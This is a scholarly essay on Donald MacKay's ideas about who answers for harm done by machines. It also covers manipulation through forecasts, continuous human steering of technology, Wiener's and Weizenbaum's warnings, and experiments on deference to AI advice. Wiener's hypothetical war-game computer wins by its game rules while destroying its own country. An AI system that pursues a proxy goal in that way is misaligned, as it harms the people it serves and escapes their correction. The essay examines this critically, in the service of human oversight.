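MacKay gives no rule in *From Mechanism to Mind* or *Machines, Brains, and Persons* for assigning blame when a machine does harm. The abstract of his conference paper in *Artificial Intelligence?* (MacKay, 1985) is about a different responsibility, the duty of Christians to pursue the opportunities for doing good that technology provides. In it, he urges them to explore the potential of artificial intelligence and not to denigrate it in the supposed interests of protecting our humanity.

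However, if Bloggs steals a document while he is being Joe, Bloggs is the thief, and no court would release him on the ground that Joe did it. A rule-following program is like Joe with no Bloggs playing the part. We can infer that if responsibility depends on making decisions, we have to look for those decisions among the people who wrote, supplied and used the program.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline denied liability for the error. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that argument remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay.

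Several people's decisions often contribute to what a machine does. *Computational Systems, Responsibility and Moral Sensibility* describes a barefoot doctor who consults a medical expert system by satellite and follows its recommendations, perhaps without understanding the tests or the treatment. She decided to trust the system, someone else decided to equip her with it, and its programmers decided how it would reach its conclusions. We can't use MacKay's test to divide the blame among them, but it does rule out giving the expert system a share if the system embodies nobody.

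An artificial person who could weigh reasons and decide would itself be answerable for the decision, and could no more use its mechanical brain as an excuse than we can. MacKay's idea of artificial procreation suggests that its makers would be like parents, whom we don't usually blame for what their grown-up children decide. But the makers might have chosen far more about an artificial person than parents choose about a child. MacKay told Watkins that anyone who manipulates a person's brain takes on part of the responsibility, so an engineer who built an irresistible urge into an artificial person should presumably keep some of the blame.

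Responsibility is also harder to assign if a machine can be copied. In 1952 MacKay said that complete knowledge of a machine's state just before its destruction could enable someone to reproduce its personality in a new mechanism. Anyone who could do this could make two copies, and it is not obvious which should answer for what the original had done. In 1985 he added that replicating behaviour patterns would not be enough to guarantee that the same individual had returned. That is a reason to hesitate before blaming either copy, but it leaves open what else we should look for.

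### Shakespeare and Macbeth

In the Oxford lecture "Christian Priorities in Science", MacKay (1987) explained how God could give being to everything people do without sharing their guilt. He compared this to Shakespeare, whom nobody could sensibly blame for helping Macbeth to commit murder. The whole play depends on Shakespeare, but he does not carry out part of the murder, and within the play Macbeth is fully responsible for it.

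When Macbeth kills King Duncan, Shakespeare is not to blame, because Duncan exists only in the play and nobody in Shakespeare's own world dies. The maker of a machine cannot use the same excuse and say that they only wrote the program and the machine did the harm, because the maker lives in the same world as the people it injures. Similarly, if a theatre company used a real dagger and the actor playing Duncan bled, people would ask who had supplied it.

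MacKay's distinction between creation and procreation leads to the same conclusion. The remark about Shakespeare concerns a creator, and MacKay denied that people would be creators in that sense even if they made a conscious machine. The difference between Duncan and a real victim also raises a problem for the remark in its original use. If God cares about people, as MacKay believed, their deaths matter to God in a way that Duncan's could not matter to Shakespeare.

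### Harm that nobody foresaw

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a problem with machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them, and if the machine is not a fit subject for blame either, there is nobody left to hold responsible.

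MacKay discussed unforeseen harm in the Oxford lecture, though his examples were farming and pesticides. In the 1930s ploughing helped turn parts of the American plains into the Dust Bowl. MacKay thought it wrong to blame this simply on greed, because selfless people trying to feed the hungry might have made the same mistake. He said that a conscientious person might likewise have thought it responsible to spray DDT on a large scale. "Selfish unheeding of foreseeable costs and risks is indeed inexcusable", he wrote, but human beings have limited knowledge as well as bad motives, and even the best motives do not protect them from risks they cannot foresee. On this view, nobody may be to blame for a terrible harm, whether or not a learning machine was involved.

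Such cases should be rarer than Matthias's argument suggests, because people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. Someone who lets a fierce dog loose in a park can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. The builder of MacKay's word machine could predict that some of its sentences would be false or insulting, even without being able to predict the sentences themselves. Makers who know that they cannot predict a machine's behaviour should take that into account when deciding whether to release it. MacKay warned that a single well-intentioned error in applying science on a large scale could do far more damage than a bull in a china shop. Makers who have heard such a warning cannot claim to be surprised that something went wrong, though they may be surprised by the form it took.

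A careful maker's machine may still do a kind of harm that no one could have foreseen. In such cases, it helps to separate blame from compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, lets injured people claim for damage from a defect without proving fault, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so some victims may get nothing. Even those who receive money may want someone to admit wrongdoing. If everyone took proper care, nobody can honestly do so, and MacKay thought Christians should resist the temptation to "ferret around" for a sin to blame.

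## Handing over judgement to machines and to those who run them

In his two 1985 Oxford lectures, MacKay discussed computers, technology and duty but did not explicitly warn against leaving decisions to computers. He worried more about people who use science to steer others. In *Summing Up of ASA/RSCF Conference* (1986), he thought engineers might one day match the complexity of the human brain, with its 10¹⁴ or more connections, by letting machines shape their own connections in response to feedback. The only danger he mentioned there was that some unbelievers would take such machines to show that human beings are nothing special.

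MacKay had written about computers and conduct since the 1960s, in "Machines and Societies" (1963), "The Mechanization of Normative Behavior" (1967) and an article for *The Times*, "Human Personality and the Computer" (1968). In "Information Technology and the Manipulability of Man" (1968), he argued that the new theory of communication and control gives a would-be manipulator powerful tools, but also helps us to see what manipulation is and where its limits lie. He thought that telling people what they are going to do usually manipulates them more than it informs them. A note to *'Value-Free Knowledge'* (1980) refers readers to the 1963 and 1968 papers, and to a chapter of his book *Human Science and Human Dignity* (1979), for the implications of this point.

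### Manipulation and dialogue

According to MacKay, manipulators have to keep themselves separate from the people they manipulate, so that those people's responses cannot upset the plan. He suggested that helping someone becomes manipulation when one-way action replaces two-way dialogue.

MacKay extended his argument about a single person's choice to dialogue. Suppose Anna and her brother Ben are deciding whether to sell their late mother's house. Each tries to understand what the other wants and is willing to change their mind. A complete description of either sibling's brain would have to include that sibling's picture of what the other is thinking. As with the tea, a full forecast would go out of date once Anna read it, and here her reaction would also change Ben's thoughts. MacKay concluded that there is no complete forecast that either of them would be bound to accept, so their joint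 future is open to both until they settle it. He distinguished such dialogue from "mere alternate monologue", in which people take turns to speak but neither is open to the other.

An outsider who says nothing may still be able to predict what Anna and Ben will do. MacKay says that a scientist who joins the conversation will probably lose that ability by becoming part of the system. This limits manipulation, because people who want to keep their power to predict others have to avoid being changed by them, and so have a motive not to listen.

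Opinion polls were MacKay's main example of manipulation that passes for a service. A clever enough pollster might predict an election and also work out how the poll's timing and content would change the result. MacKay cited a 1954 paper by the economist Herbert Simon on voters who move toward the leader or the underdog. Let *P* be the percentage that the pollster publishes for a candidate, and *f*(*P*) the percentage the candidate then receives. Simon proved that if *f* is continuous, there is at least one value of *P* for which *f*(*P*) = *P*, so the pollster can publish a forecast that will come true.

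There may be more than one such value. If publishing 45% would discourage enough supporters to produce a result of 45%, and publishing 55% would attract enough to produce 55%, the pollster can choose the winner without publishing anything false. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster left people's choices alone. MacKay compared such forecasts to a back-seat passenger's cry of "You'll be in the ditch in a minute", which works as advice. He wanted to call them "assessments" instead of knowledge. He also asked, without answering, who should license people to exercise this kind of influence and who should pay them.

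MacKay recognised that cutting off dialogue is sometimes legitimate. A surgeon cannot consult an anaesthetised patient, but the two remain accountable to each other. A confidence trickster is a harder case, because he listens to his victim and adjusts his story to every reply. MacKay's remark about keeping the target isolated therefore needs refining. The trickster wants information from his victim but will not let the victim change his goal. The same is true of a company that tests thousands of messages on its users to find out which ones keep them online, because the users have no say in that goal.

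"Biblical Perspectives on Human Engineering" came out of a conference at Wheaton College, near Chicago, where scientists and theologians discussed changing people by genetics, drugs, brain surgery and conditioning. According to the magazine Christianity Today, the psychologist Perry London warned there that control technology could produce consent and conformity while people still felt free. MacKay's argument about prediction does not help here, just as it did not help with Watkins's device for intervening in a person's brain. His contrast between dialogue and manipulation is more useful, because it concerns how people came by their wishes. Another speaker, Elliot Valenstein, thought such fears exaggerated. He said that drugs might lift a person's mood, but that this is very different from controlling the content of their thoughts.

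MacKay did not want Christians to reject human engineering altogether. He told the conference that humility is different from inertia, and that "God is the giver of new knowledge, and we are responsible for its use." He also warned that phrases such as "the sanctity of life" can become slogans that let people prejudge a question.

### Maps and destinations

In *Christian Priorities in Science* (1987), MacKay compares scientists to map-makers, who should keep their own preferences out of the map because they cannot know what its users will value. But making and using a map involves value judgements at every stage. MacKay lists a dozen, including what to map, which research methods are acceptable, what to publish and which applications to encourage.

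A good map makes its users more accountable, because they have "lost the innocence of ignorance". In the *Summing Up*, MacKay imagines a steward whose master asks, after something has gone wrong, whether he should have expected it, given what he knew. But a steward's knowledge is always incomplete. MacKay had seen someone attacked in print for basing decisions on "our present limited knowledge", and replied that responsible people have nothing else to base them on.

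We can infer how this applies to computers. A program that estimates a patient's chance of having cancer supplies a map. If it recommends a biopsy, someone has already made a value judgement. Suppose the designers consider a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and let *p* be the probability of cancer. The program should recommend a biopsy when 19*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 5%. If they considered a missed cancer only nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10%. A doctor who sees only the word "biopsy" may take it for a medical finding, although it depends partly on how bad someone thought an unnecessary biopsy would be. On MacKay's principles, someone has to answer for choosing the ratio of 19, and the patient should have a say in it.

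### The driver who keeps steering

Much of the Oxford lecture answers the theologian Oliver O'Donovan's *Begotten or Made?* (1984). As MacKay presents it, O'Donovan argues that an action has an end, after which we have to let it go and trust in providence, and that people who try to "fashion the future" refuse to let go and so claim responsibility for the whole course of history.

MacKay replied that nobody in their right mind thinks technology could give anyone total control of the future. He then described a Christian driving a carload of people to work. The driver constantly watches the road and corrects the steering, which engineers call closed-loop action. Letting go of the wheel as a sign of faith would be immoral. Open-loop action, such as throwing a ball, fits O'Donovan's description, but a great many everyday actions do not. MacKay thought the same was true of larger undertakings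 on which a whole community's health may depend. He thought the moral question was whether people steer in obedience to God or in defiance.

The example of the driver shows that continuous control is not wrong in itself. Steering a society is different from steering a car because a society consists of people. Passengers can tell the driver where they want to go or ask to get out, but a government may give its citizens no such opportunity. The missing condition, which comes from MacKay's own account of manipulation, is that those who steer must also be open to the people they are steering.

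His discussion of population growth shows why this matters. Christian compassion had helped to reduce infant mortality in the previous century without a matching effort to limit births, and MacKay blamed this imbalance for later starvation. He called it "hopelessly shortsighted" to rely on better farming. Yet since he spoke, birth rates have fallen across most of the world and food production has grown faster than population. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980. As the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has documented, the missile scientist Song Jian helped make the case for it with population forecasts based on control theory. Officials enforced the policy with fines, and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations. MacKay did not recommend coercion, but a government that shared his confidence in the forecast could have believed it was acting responsibly.

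MacKay knew that well-meant action can go badly wrong, as his examples of DDT and the Dust Bowl show, but he was impatient with Christians who attacked science. They reminded him of the Greek myth of Prometheus, in which the gods resent human knowledge. He thought the Bible instead invites people to explore the world as God's servants. He sympathised with the biologist Peter Medawar, who had quoted *The Times* on Edwin Chadwick's campaign for the Public Health Act of 1848: "England wants to be clean, but not cleaned by Chadwick."

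Chadwick's career supports both sides of MacKay's view. Public sanitation eventually saved a great many lives. But Chadwick believed foul air caused disease, and during the cholera epidemic of 1848–49 he had London's sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. The remedy was better sanitation, which London got after others traced cholera to the water.

### Wiener's objection: steering too late

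The driver in MacKay's example can see the road, and the car responds quickly. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already described what happens when these conditions fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before the brakes begin to work. People supervising a machine that acts much faster than they can think are in the same position. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million.

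An off switch is not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people without this knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. He also imagined the owner of a bottle factory run by a machine set to maximize output. The owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

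Wiener saw that the mismatch also causes trouble when the process is much slower than the person. In a shower with a long pipe, you turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again, and then get scalded, because you were making each correction with out-of-date information. The damage from DDT took years to become clear, and by then farmers were using it across whole continents. Closed-loop action on this scale can be worse than doing nothing if those in charge overreact to old information.

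Wiener advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. His example was a computer that learns to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country. MacKay would have found this advice hard to follow. He agreed with Geoffrey Vickers, a writer on management, that learning what to want is usually harder than learning how to get it. If so, it is risky to depend on getting the purpose right at the start. MacKay's principles suggest that we should instead slow such a machine down, or limit what it can do, until people can correct it in time.

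### Weizenbaum's charge of abdication

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, charged in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that policy makers had "abdicated their decision-making responsibility to a technology they don't understand", an accusation MacKay does not make in his Oxford lectures. Weizenbaum had in mind the programs that selected targets in Vietnam and others that ran war games at the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched such systems together over years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use.

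Weizenbaum thought that, as a result, the systems made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody dared change the rules in case the whole system stopped working. He contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Someone who disagreed with Mathlab's answer was disagreeing with a mathematical theory, which they could look up and dispute. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree.

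Others in the field shared the worry. In 1972 ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. Weizenbaum's article was among their papers. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reports that the risks they discussed included "loss of freedom through transfer of decision-taking from people to machines". They also feared losing control of systems too complex to understand. Yet they put off acting on these risks, and one of them, John McCarthy, said it was too early even to speculate. Powell considers this excuse disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding.

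Weizenbaum went further than MacKay's principles allow when he wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". Even if nobody in the Pentagon understands a program, someone decided to use it, and someone decides each day to keep using it. MacKay's steward could not excuse himself by saying he had handed the estate over to a system he did not understand. Weizenbaum himself held computer scientists responsible for what they build, and urged them to make the limits of their systems "brilliantly clear". His complaint is more convincing as a description of how it becomes hard to tell who is responsible. It also exposes another gap in the example of the driver, who may have plenty of time to react and still be unable to tell which way to turn the wheel.

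### How far people defer to AI

Recent experiments suggest that people often follow a machine's advice even when they could check it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some of them could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern.

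Professional training does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The trial was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients than with written cases.

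Neither experiment shows that people should ignore AI. In Shaw and Nave's study, people with a reliable chatbot did much better than people without one, and it is sensible to trust a source that has usually been right. MacKay's steward has to act on the best knowledge available, which may well come from a machine. The extra confidence that people felt when the chatbot was wrong is more worrying, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. An organisation that keeps a person in charge of an AI system therefore needs to find out how often that person notices the system's mistakes, for instance by planting some, as these researchers did.
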